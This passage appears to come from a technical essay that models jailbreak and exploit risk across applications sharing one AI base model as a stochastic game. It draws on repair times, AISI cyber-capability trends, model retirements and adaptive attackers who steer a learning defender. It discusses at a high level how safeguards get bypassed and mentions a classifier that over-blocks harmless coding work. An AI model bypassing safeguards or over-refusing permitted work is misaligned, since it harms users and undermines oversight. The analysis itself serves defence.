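| 0.2 | 5 months | 5.70 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 4.20 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 months | 3.53 | 51% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 1 month | 3.20 | 40% | 54% |

The average times ignore the chance that the game ends first. Raising the chance of repair from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the value from 4.20 to 3.53, a 16% reduction. It also lets the defender spend more time on the layers. The attacker then works on the base more often, and the monthly chance of an exploit rises from 2.2% to 3.4%. The total loss still falls because each exploit does less damage when repair is faster.

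Even if the provider is certain to close the exploit after one month, the value is still 3.20, well above the 2.00 with separate bases, because the attacker gets one month of access to all ten applications. To remove that advantage, the provider would have to close the exploit before the attacker had used it widely.

### How long real flaws stay open

Nobody appears to have published repair times for a large sample of base-model flaws, so the evidence consists of a few cases and comparisons with ordinary software.

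The best-documented case is the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5. Amazon researchers had reported the technique, and the government issued its order on 12 June 2026. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A repair within eighteen days supports a monthly chance of repair above 0.5. But the company was under unusual pressure because its newest models were switched off, and the eighteen days don't include the time between the technique's discovery and the order. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a drawback the game leaves out.

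Like this classifier, a repair in the game stops one exploit but doesn't make the next one harder to find. It returns the players to the healthy state, where the attacker has the same chance of finding another exploit as before.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) provides a rare comparison between providers. It describes a side-channel attack that infers a conversation's topic from the size and timing of encrypted messages. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Those four repairs took a little under three months on average, which implies a monthly chance of repair of roughly 0.36. Other providers declined to fix the problem or had not replied by November, so the rate for all 28 must be lower. The flaw lies in how services send their answers, not in any model's weights, so using several base models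 would have given little protection against it.

Ordinary software has much better records of repairs. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined a decade of these records to see whether AI systems that find vulnerabilities had changed how quickly vendors repair them. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) covers the software packages that language-model projects depend on. The table converts the median repair times from both papers into monthly chances of repair, assuming the chance stays constant. For a median of $m$ months, the monthly chance is $1 - 0.5^{1/m}$.

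| Flaws | Median time to a fix | Equivalent monthly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reported through the Zero Day Initiative, 2016–2026 | 96–119 days, depending on the year | 0.16–0.19 |
| Reported to Google's Chrome by outsiders, 2026 | 36–45 days | 0.37–0.44 |
| In packages used by language-model projects, if fixed after disclosure | 25 days | 0.56 |
| Critical flaws in those packages | 15 days | 0.75 |

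The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to software vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. Its figures cover only flaws that the vendor fixed. Times in the first two rows run from a private report, while those in the last two run from public disclosure.

These figures make 0.5 a reasonable guess for a provider that knows about the flaw and takes it seriously, and 0.8 an optimistic one. But the game counts time from when the attacker has a working exploit, which may be long before the provider hears of it. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that attacks using unknown flaws in ordinary software lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. If base-model exploits stayed secret that long, the monthly chance would be about 0.1 and the value 7.96, nearly twice that in the original example. A hosted provider may detect misuse sooner, but none of these sources measures how much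 sooner.

Some vulnerability reports may never reach the right person. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that only 64% of 264 AI companies had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to do so, while many application developers published generic documents that didn't address AI security. This suggests that the base model would be repaired faster than the layers around it, which are never repaired in the game.

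Repairs can also fail, or reach only some users. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. LiteLLM, a program that companies install to connect their systems to AI models, had both problems. According to etn.se's *AI:s säkerhetspatch knäcktes på en sekund*, researchers at TrendAI found that 65% of 4,459 installations reachable over the internet ran a version older than the patch. They also bypassed the patch in under a second. In this respect, LiteLLM is closer to an open-weight model than to a hosted one, because each company has to update its own copy.

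One repair rate is also unlikely to fit every flaw. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks allows a higher severity for those that have no near-term mitigation because they exploit a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Comet's difficulty in telling web text from commands might be an example. A flaw that can be fixed by blocking a phrase could have a monthly repair chance of 0.8, and a flaw like Comet's could have one of 0.1, so the average wouldn't describe either.

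### Which conclusions depend on the numbers

The results are more sensitive to the chance of finding an exploit than to the repair chance, and both inputs are invented. Halving both discovery chances, to 0.02 and 0.05, lowers the value for ten applications from 4.20 to 3.04, a bigger improvement than raising the repair chance from 0.5 to 0.8. If an unguarded base had less than about a 2.5% chance of yielding an exploit each month, the attacker would never work on it, and sharing a base would do no harm in this game.

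Real discovery chances are hard to estimate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. It also reports that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Dividing the game's discovery chances by 40 would put the base model's chance well below the level at which anyone attacks it. However, expert hours don't translate directly into a monthly probability, and a model can resist biological misuse better than it resists other attacks.

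The game also assumes that every application suffers from the exploit. The solution depends only on the total loss, so 0.5 per application could equally mean that half of them lose 1 each. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, three-quarters of reliable prompts carried over between models with a common base. If an exploit worked on the same share of applications, ten applications would count as 7.5 and the value of the game would be 3.68. Prompts that work on every model seem to be much rarer, though attackers would naturally look for them. In a comparison of twelve models, Chang and colleagues found that 4.7% of their 3,212 prompts worked on every model at least nine times in ten.

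So the thresholds of three and seventeen applications, and the finding that a shared base roughly doubles the loss, depend on the invented numbers. Other results follow from the game's structure and hold whatever the numbers, under certain conditions. If an open exploit is worth more to the attacker than the healthy state, adding applications to the base can't lower the value and closing exploits faster can't raise it. Wherever both players randomise, a larger prize makes the attacker work on the base less often, provided that guarding each target reduces the attacker's gain from attacking it.

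These results still assume a single defender who bears every loss, and discovery and repair chances that stay the same every month.

### The worst month

The value of 4.20 is the defender's expected total loss, or 0.42 a month over the game's average length of ten months. The losses are uneven, because the defender loses at most 0.5 in a healthy month but 5 in an exploited one. When both sides play their equilibrium strategies, the attacker finds an exploit in only about 17% of games. Exploited months make up 3.5% of all months but account for 42% of the expected loss.

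Doubling the number of applications from ten to twenty raises the value of the game by 46% but doubles the loss in the worst month, from 5 to 10. Raising the repair chance to 0.8 lowers the value and shortens the bad periods, but doesn't change the loss in an exploited month.

If ten simultaneous failures do more harm than ten separate ones, as in the hospital example, the modeller can add the extra harm to the payoffs. Suppose the loss in an exploited month is 20 instead of 5. Both players then choose the base every month, and the value rises to 12.3. With ten separate bases it stays at 2.00, so the loss from sharing a base is now about six times the loss from using separate ones.

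## Where the assumption of stationarity fails

In the worked game, the attacker's chance of finding an exploit in an unguarded base model is 10% every month. Shapley's equation for the value of each state assumes that the transition probabilities, the list of states and the payoffs never change, which is why the players lose nothing by using stationary strategies. The equation also assumes that both players always know the current state. With base models, each of these assumptions can fail within months.

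Modellers can often repair such a failure by adding a variable to the state, but only if that variable changes according to a constant rule. For example, if attackers are busier in some months than in others, the modeller can split every state in two, one version for busy months and one for quiet ones. The larger game is time-homogeneous again as long as the probabilities of moving between busy and quiet months stay fixed.

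### Attackers' chances of success

The transition probabilities depend on how good attackers are, and attackers' tools are improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends.

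AISI could not tell whether those two models marked a new, faster trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the model's limit. The 4.7-month estimate is steadier, since leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

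On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test so far. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team.

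The improvement also comes in jumps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30% for GPT-6 Astra on medium-difficulty challenges, and from 14% to 63% on easy ones. Most of the change comes on the day a new model is released, which a monthly average would hide.

Attackers can't always use the best models because the companies that host them try to block misuse, but attackers can run open-weight models privately. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its earlier measurements. Attackers who rely on open-weight models therefore get the same improvements later, but the delay is shrinking.

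The game in the worked example lasts ten months on average. In that time, a quantity that doubles every 8 months grows 2.4-fold, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 4.4-fold. But these tests involve attacks on networks and ordinary software, so they don't measure the chance of finding an exploit against a base model. A model that can complete tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as likely to find a jailbreak.

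Base models are also getting harder to exploit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. The 40-fold rise in the time AISI's testers needed to find a jailbreak is further evidence of this trend. The chance of discovery could therefore rise or fall over time, and it could even rise for applications on an old model while falling for those that have moved to a new one.

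Adding the attacker's skill to the state would help if skill had a few known levels and a fixed chance of moving from each to the next. With three levels, the worked game would have six states instead of two. But a trend without a ceiling needs unlimited levels, and nobody knows the chances of moving between them. AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months, and warns that its fitted curve isn't a prediction.

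### What an outdated strategy costs

The ten-application game shows how much a defender can lose by ignoring such a drift. Suppose the chance of finding an exploit doubles, from 10% to 20% a month if nobody guards the base and from 4% to 8% if the defender does. The equation for the healthy state becomes

$$0.1V_H = \text{val}\begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.18D & 0.072D \end{bmatrix},$$

where $D$ is again the amount by which an exploit improves the attacker's position.

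A defender who recomputes the strategy now guards the base every month. The attacker still earns $0.072D$, or 0.58 a month, from working on the guarded base. This is more than the 0.5 from an unguarded layer, so the attacker also chooses the base every month. Substituting $0.1V_H = 0.072D$ into $D = (5 - 0.1V_H)/0.55$ gives $D = 8.04$ and $V_H = 5.79$.

If the defender keeps guarding the base 73% of the time, which was right before the chances doubled, an attack on the base earns $(0.18 - 0.108 \times 0.733)D$, or about $0.101D$. This gives $D = 7.68$ and a total loss of 7.75, which is 34% more than 5.79. The drift itself raises the loss by 1.59, from 4.20 to 5.79, and the outdated strategy adds another 1.96.

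Nearly all of that extra loss arises because the attacker notices the change, abandons the layers and works on the base every month. The monthly chance of an exploit rises fivefold, from 2.2% to 11%, although the chances in the rules only doubled. If the attacker also kept to the old strategy and worked on the base only 40% of the time, the defender would lose 5.76 in total.

If the attacker practises on a private copy of the model, the defender sees only that attacks on the application layers have stopped, and may mistake this for good news. About half of all games end before the attacker finds an exploit, and in those games the defender never learns that the strategy was out of date.

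| Both chances of finding an exploit | Loss if the defender recomputes | Loss if the defender keeps the old 73% | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | 3.04 | 4.20 | 38% |
| Rise by a tenth | 4.35 | 4.58 | 5% |
| Double | 5.79 | 7.75 | 34% |

The first row shows that an outdated strategy also does worse than an updated one when the drift favours the defender. A defender who doesn't know that the base has become safer keeps guarding it too often and leaves the layers open, so the loss stays at 4.20 when it could have fallen to 3.04.

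### Models that disappear

A change of base model can remove a state from the game. Once a provider switches off a model, the state "the attacker has an exploit against this model" no longer involves any danger to the model's former users. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists the retirement dates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had announced by mid-November 2026. The table measures each model's lifetime from the date in its name, which is roughly its release date. The last column gives the chance that a game with a 90% chance of continuing each month would outlast the model if both began on the same day.

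| Model | Date in its name | Retirement date | Lifetime | Chance that the game lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 30 months | 4% |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (tentative) | 14 months | 23% |

All four models last longer than the average game of ten months, but developers can adopt a model, and an attacker can start on it, at any time. If the game begins at a random point in a sixteen-month lifetime, the chance that the provider retires the model before the game ends is about one half.

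Demirer and colleagues found that the most popular model usually keeps its place for only a few months, so an exploit against it may become less valuable long before the model becomes unavailable.

Providers announce the date when they will retire a model, so the game's 10% chance of ending each month, which would treat retirement as random, does not represent it correctly. OpenAI told developers on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 and o3 would stop working on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). OpenAI usually gives six months' notice for generally available models.

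Both players should take a known retirement date into account. If nothing carries over to the next model, an exploit found in the last month is worthless to the attacker, because it can't do harm until the month after. The defender therefore shouldn't guard the base in the last month. If we solve the ten-application game backwards from there, the defender should guard the base 41% of the time with two months left, 62% with three and 69% with four, compared with 73% when no retirement is in sight. Including the number of months left in the game's state fully solves this problem, and the stationary strategy is badly wrong only near the end.

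The period after the retirement is harder to model, because the applications have to move to another base model. Before anyone has attacked the new model, a modeller would need to know how likely it is to yield an exploit, and might not even know which model it will be. In mid-November, TecAdmin's calendar listed GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for the larger retiring models, but by the start of December OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 Sol.

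A defender who changes base models cannot assume that the attacker has to start again. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, a prompt that reliably broke one model had a 59% chance of reliably breaking another with a different base and different training data. An exploit may therefore still work after the change, while filters tuned to the old model may work less well with the new one.

Providers also differ in what happens when a model is retired and developers take no action. Requests to OpenAI's retired models return an error, and fine-tuned copies that OpenAI hosts stop on the same day as their base. From 1 December 2026, Google was to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash automatically. An application's base model can therefore change without its developer doing anything, and a developer who missed the notice may not know about the change. Open weights on a developer's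 own machine have no retirement date, so their flaws can remain in use indefinitely.

### Applications that change their base

The edges of the influence network can change even if every model stays available. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, that it would stop providing models to Cursor, a popular coding tool SpaceX had just bought. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and said Cursor would get no future models in the meantime. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

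The shutoff didn't happen. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first extended Cursor's access beyond the deadline, then announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, now called Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and also gets the GPT-6 family. The agreement has stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. A modeller who had deleted the connection in August would have had to restore it in December and add the newer models.

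This particular connection was thin. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) quotes Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic. The weight in the influence network might therefore be nearer 0.05 than the 0.7 in the earlier example of a base model with 29 applications. (Traffic is only a rough guide, since customers may use OpenAI's models for the work they value most.)

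Larger changes matter more. Suppose the number of applications on a base rises from five to ten, but the defender keeps guarding the base 31% of the time, which was right for five. The attacker then works on the base every month, and the defender loses 5.87 in total instead of 4.20, or 40% more. Relative to the best response, an undetected doubling of the number of applications increases the defender's loss slightly more than an undetected doubling of the attacker's chances.

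Model retirements can push applications onto the same base. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, o3, and the "pro" version of each. If every developer followed that advice, applications spread over four models would all move to one. In the worked game, the expected loss is 3.16 when ten applications are divided equally between two bases and 4.20 when all ten share one, so merging two bases raises the expected loss by a third. This assumes that the two old models had separate flaws, which is doubtful for models from the same company.

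Prices may have the opposite effect. Moving from GPT-5 mini to its recommended replacement quadruples the input price and raises the output price from $2 to $5 per million tokens, and TecAdmin suggests that developers with simple, high-volume work try a cheaper model first. Some developers may switch to another provider.

A modeller can add the number of applications on each base to the state. With one base and up to ten applications, the two states become 22. The transitions between them can depend on the players' actions, such as when developers leave after an exploit. But this method needs a stable probability for each transition, and the Cursor dispute depended on an acquisition, a contract clause and three months of negotiation. Records of past switching would not have provided a probability for those events.

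### Exploits that the defender cannot see

A repair returns the worked game to the healthy state, but in practice, after the provider stops a particular jailbreak, the attacker and everyone who has read about it still know how it worked and can look for variations. The game's state could include the number of techniques that attackers know. That number can only rise, so a repair would return the system to a healthy state in which the attacker knows more than before.

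The more serious problem is that the defender may not know which state the game is in. The less likely the provider is to notice an open exploit, the less a period without detections shows that there isn't one. Suppose the attacker has a 2.2% chance of finding an exploit in each healthy month, as in the equilibrium for ten applications, and the provider has a 50% chance each month of noticing an open exploit. After a year without a detection, there is still a 4% chance that an exploit is open. If the provider has only a 10% chance of noticing each month, that chance is 15% after a year and slowly approaches 22% if the provider continues to notice nothing.

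The hidden state does little harm in the worked game because the defender has no choice to make in an exploited month. A real provider, however, could search for signs of misuse or ask its customers to suspend risky tools, and it would want to know whether the chance of an open exploit is 4% or 22% before doing either.

Adding the defender's estimate to the state only partly fixes this. The estimate can be any number between 0 and 1, so the game no longer has a finite number of states and Shapley's theorem no longer applies. Also, only the attacker knows whether an exploit exists. The attacker must then guess what the defender believes, because that determines how the defender will act. This makes the game a partially observable stochastic game, which is much harder to solve.

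### Attackers who respond to the defence

*CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) used a partially observable game to compare rules for deciding which software flaws to patch first. The simulated company had office computers, a public web server and industrial machinery. The defender could not see how far an attack had progressed, so it estimated the probability that it had reached each stage. The attacker could not see which flaws the defender had patched, and revised its estimates after every success or failure. If an exploit failed, for example, the attacker raised its estimate of the probability that the defender had patched that flaw.

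Four of the five patching rules had fixed priorities. The fifth, CyGATE, changed its priorities during the attack, using a learning algorithm to choose among several preset weightings based on how many machines the attacker held, how many serious flaws remained and how much money was left. Each rule had 100 simulated runs, with a budget of $7,500 for the defender and $15,000 for the attacker.

| What the rule patches first | Runs with no compromise | Value protected | Spent on patching | Value minus spending |
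|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most severe flaws | 7% | $168,870 | $3,722 | $165,148 |
| Severe flaws that attackers are likely to use | 6% | $166,640 | $6,815 | $159,825 |
| Flaws on the most valuable machines | 11% | $172,390 | $3,885 | $168,505 |
| Flaws with the most risk per dollar of repair | 7% | $171,340 | $5,671 | $165,669 |
| Changing priorities (CyGATE) | 21% | $175,510 | $7,266 | $168,244 |

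The adaptive rule protected the most value and prevented every compromise in about twice as many runs as the best fixed rule. Attackers' attempts to move from one machine to another succeeded 17.8% of the time under the adaptive rule, compared with 22.5% to 29.4% under the fixed rules. But the adaptive rule used nearly all of its budget. Jiang and colleagues calculate the defender's net result as the value protected minus spending, and on that measure the fixed rule that protects valuable machines comes out $261 ahead.

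The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting. CyGATE had information about current attack campaigns that the fixed rules ignored, and it spent almost twice as much as the rule in second place. The study describes both an attacker who follows a fixed script and one who adapts, but the main results don't separate the two, so they can't show whether fixed rules lose more when the attacker responds to them.

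Even the adaptive defence in this study depends on the past, because Jiang and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities partly from attack logs and records of known flaws, which reflect what attackers did against earlier defences. In the ten-application game, the attacker worked on the base 40% of the time in logs from before the chances doubled. Someone who knew about the doubling but relied on those logs would expect an exploit in 4.5% of healthy months, but the true figure against the old defence is 11%.

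### An attacker who knows how the defender learns

A defender who learns from experience avoids keeping an outdated strategy, but an attacker who knows the learning rule can exploit it. Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, using the three-node network of Nguyen and colleagues with the same node values, support and probabilities.

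Their defender uses Q-learning, a standard method that needs no model of the game. The defender keeps a table with an estimate $q(s,d)$ of the long-run reward from each action $d$ in each state $s$. After a stage that brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the defender updates one entry:

$$q(s,d) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q(s,d) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{d'} q(s',d')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.05, so each new observation moved the estimate 5% of the way towards the value implied by the latest stage. For example, an entry of −10 would become −10.5 if that value were −20. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.95, so each stage's reward counted for 5% less than the previous stage's.

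The defender picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q(s,d)/\tau}$, so it favors actions with higher estimates but doesn't always take the highest. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. If there are two actions and one has an estimate 1 higher than the other, the defender takes it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 62% of the time at a temperature of 2. The experiments covered several temperatures, up to 2.

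The attacker in this study knows the rules of the game and the defender's learning rule, and sees every action. It can therefore reproduce the defender's table exactly and calculate the probability of each defensive action before choosing its own. This turns the game into a decision problem for one player, in which the state includes both the network's condition and the defender's table. The table has 36 numbers, one for each of four actions in each of nine states (the eight combinations of standing and fallen nodes, plus the end of the game). A modeller would also account for the changing table by adding it to the state. Arslantas and colleagues prove that the attacker has an optimal strategy that depends only on this enlarged state.

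This lets the attacker plan several steps ahead. For instance, it might attack a low-value node repeatedly until the table favours guarding that node, then attack the most valuable one.

The 36 numbers can take any value in a range, so the attacker can't list every state. Arslantas and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate what each state was worth to the attacker. The larger network had three hidden layers, with 64, 64 and 32 units, and the simpler one had none. Training took 50 rounds, each with five million sample states. For each experiment, they then ran 50 trials of 2,000 games and averaged the attacker's total discounted reward.

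The informed attacker earned more against the learning defender than an attacker who also used Q-learning. The attacker's reward rose with the temperature, because a more random defender guards the wrong node more often. But the informed attacker's advantage over the Q-learning one shrank, since knowing the table is less useful when the defender follows it less closely. The attacker with the larger neural network earned more than the one with the simpler network. Both earned more than an attacker who knew the table but tried to maximize only its current-stage reward, so part of their advantage came from steering what the defender would learn.

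Arslantas and colleagues show the size of these differences only in charts. They also prove a limit on the attacker's approximation error, but it is too loose to be useful in practice, so the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments. With a discount factor of 0.95, four actions and a temperature of 1, the limit allows an error of about 12 million times the largest reward, multiplied by the greatest distance from any situation to the nearest sampled one.

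The attacker also knows far more than a real attacker would. A real attacker would have to infer the defender's learning rule and its settings from outside, and would miss many of the defender's actions. The defender is naive because it treats the attacker as part of the environment and does not check for manipulation.

The experiments don't include a defender who plays the equilibrium. By Shapley's theorem, such a defender would lose no more than the value of the game on average, even to an attacker who knew the full strategy. The three-node network never changes in this study, so learning leads to losses that a correctly calculated stationary strategy would avoid. The guarantee holds only if the strategy is calculated from the right numbers, which a learning defender doesn't need.

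### When a fixed game is good enough

A game with fixed probabilities is a sound model if the real probabilities change little during play. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to break into AISI's simulated network. If an attacker's chances of success doubled every 4.7 months, they would grow by only about 0.1% during such an attack, so a model whose stages last a few minutes can safely leave out this growth. The worked game has monthly stages and lasts ten months on average, so the same growth rate would more than quadruple the chances over a game of average length.

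How often the defender recalculates also matters. In the worked game, the defender loses 5% if the chance of finding an exploit rises by a tenth unnoticed. If that chance really did double every 4.7 months, it would rise by a tenth in about three weeks. If it doubled every five years, the same rise would take more than eight months, and a yearly review would be nearly enough.

Games with fixed chances can also bound the value of a game whose chances change. Suppose the chances of finding an exploit in the ten-application game vary from month to month but never fall below their original level or rise above twice that level. If both players know how the chances will change, the value must lie between 4.20 and 5.79 however they vary within those limits, because an exploit always improves the attacker's position and a higher chance of finding one can therefore never make the attacker worse off.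 The defender can use this range without predicting the chances for each month.

The 34% figure for the extra loss from an outdated strategy also comes from comparing two fixed games, one with the old chances and one with the new. Without the second game, nobody could say how much of the 7.75 loss the defender could have avoided. Setting up that game requires at least a plausible range for the new chances, and even that range is a guess when the applications are about to move to a model that nobody outside the provider has tested.

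## Models that allow the game to change over time

If a change follows a constant rule, the modeller can add it to the state and all of Shapley's results still hold. Suppose that in the ten-application game, a new tool has a 10% chance of appearing each month. When it appears, both players see it, and it permanently doubles the attacker's chances of finding an exploit, whether or not the defender guards the base model.

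### A jump that both players can see

The game now has four states, because the base can be healthy or exploited both before and after the jump. The chances don't change again after the jump, so the two later states form the game already solved for doubled chances. Their values are 5.79 (healthy) and 13.83 (exploited).

Let $V_H$ and $V_E$ be the values before the jump. If the game continues, next month's healthy state is worth $N_H = 0.9V_H + 0.1 \times 5.79$ on average, and next month's exploited state is worth $N_E = 0.9V_E + 0.1 \times 13.83$. With $D = N_E - N_H$, the equations are

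$$V_H = 0.9N_H + \text{val}\begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.09D & 0.036D \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V_E = 5 + 0.45(N_H + N_E).$$

The solution is $V_H = 4.95$ and $V_E = 13.25$. The prospect of a jump raises the expected loss from 4.20 to 4.95, but the defender still guards the base 73% of the time. The extra losses come later, whether or not the attacker has an exploit today, so they raise the values of both states by nearly the same amount. The gap $D$, which determines how hard each player works on the base, therefore falls only from 8.33 to 8.28.

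| Defender | Expected total loss |
|---|---|
| Plans for the jump and notices it at once | 4.95 |
| Ignores the possibility but notices the jump at once | 4.95 |
| Notices the jump after three months on average | 5.20 |
| Never notices the jump | 5.88 |

The first two rows differ by only 0.005. So in this example foresight is worth almost nothing, and nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from failing to notice the change. (The last two rows assume that the attacker notices at once.)

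This also makes the invented 10% less of a problem. If the chance of the jump were 50% each month, the defender would guard the base 72% of the time beforehand, so a bad guess about the date would hardly affect today's strategy. But the defender in this game can move the guard from one month to the next. A provider that needs half a year to train a more resistant model would have to start before the jump, so foresight would be much more valuable.

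The enlarged game represents a shared base as well as the original does, since one exploit still harms all ten applications in the same month. Solving it also takes little computation, though every added variable multiplies the number of states. Five base models, each healthy or exploited and each with three levels of attacker capability, would give $6^5 = 7{,}776$ states.

A new tool may also give attackers actions they didn't have before. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) proposes a way to prepare for this, using a simulated company network of 13 machines. The method trains defenders in the original network. It then gives attackers new actions, trains them against those defenders, and retrains the defenders against the improved attackers. This training can prepare defenders only for new kinds of attack that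 the modeller can describe in advance.

### Strategies with dates

Some changes follow a calendar instead of a fixed monthly chance. In a finite-horizon game, the modeller sets a last stage and may give every stage its own payoffs and transition probabilities. The solution starts at the end. If $v_k^t$ is the value of state $k$ at date $t$, then

$$v_k^t = \text{val}\left[a_k^t(i,j) + \sum_l p_{kl}^t(i,j)\,v_l^{t+1}\right],$$

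with every value set to zero after the last date. This resembles Shapley's equation, but the unknown values appear only on the left, so one pass backwards through the dates solves the game. This procedure is called backward induction. It gives each player an optimal Markov strategy, which depends on the state and the date.

Suppose the provider will retire the base model after twelve months and nothing carries over to its successor. The chances of finding an exploit start at 10% and 4% and double every 4.7 months. (That is AISI's doubling time for hacking tasks, borrowed here only as an illustration.) The game still has a 10% chance of ending early each month. The defender's strategy is then:

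| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the defender guards the base | 73% | 81% | 88% | 95% | 100% | 0% |

The defender loses 3.95 in total on average. A defender who guarded the base 73% of the time every month would lose 4.94, or 25% more. The calculation requires solving only 24 one-round games, two for each month, and doubling the number of months would double the work.

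The guarantee holds only for the assumed schedule. If a researcher published a much better attack on the model in month three, the rest of the table would be out of date, and the defender would have to calculate a new one from updated estimates of the chances.

When the provider and the developers defend separately, an equilibrium in dated strategies can also be easier to find than a stationary one, even though a stationary equilibrium needs only one rule per state. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) prove that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard, where approximate means that neither player can gain more than a small fixed amount by departing from it, whatever the starting state. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The result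 holds even for two self-interested players who take turns, with payoffs discounted by half at each step.

An equilibrium is hard to find when the game can return to an earlier state, because the best action in a state then depends on what the players will do when they reach that state again. The proof uses small groups of states to imitate the gates of a circuit, so finding an equilibrium would also give values that satisfy every gate. If each state includes the date, the game can't return to an earlier state, and the players can choose their actions for the last month first without needing to revise them.

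This problem arises when the provider, the developers and the attacker each have their own payoffs. It doesn't affect the ten-application game, which is two-player and zero-sum. Cutting off a game with no fixed end loses little accuracy. If the game has a 10% chance of ending each month, the chance that it lasts beyond 46 months is below 1%.

Backward induction must still solve a one-round game for each state and date. If several self-interested players move at once, even that game can have an ordinary equilibrium that is hard to find. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains on average by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendation. A provider and its customers could perhaps agree on such a signal, but it's unclear who would send one to the attacker.

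They also give an algorithm for players who must learn the rules by playing. The number of practice games it needs grows polynomially, which theorists count as efficient, but the bound includes the game's length to the tenth power. For a 46-month game, that factor alone is about $4 \times 10^{16}$.

### Acting on beliefs about a hidden state

Both kinds of model so far assume that the defender knows when the attacker has an exploit. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its game, the state is the number of compromised servers. At each step, the attacker can wait or try to compromise one more server. The defender can wait or restore all the servers, which interrupts service. The attacker knows the state and everything the defender knows. The defender sees only security alerts and must work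 out a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state.

The defender updates this belief with Bayes' rule. One experiment applies the same rule to a simpler question, whether an address belongs to a client or an attacker. The table shows how often each kind of traffic produced each alert before and after a change at step 50.

| Alert | Client, before | Attacker, before | Client, after | Attacker, after |
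|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
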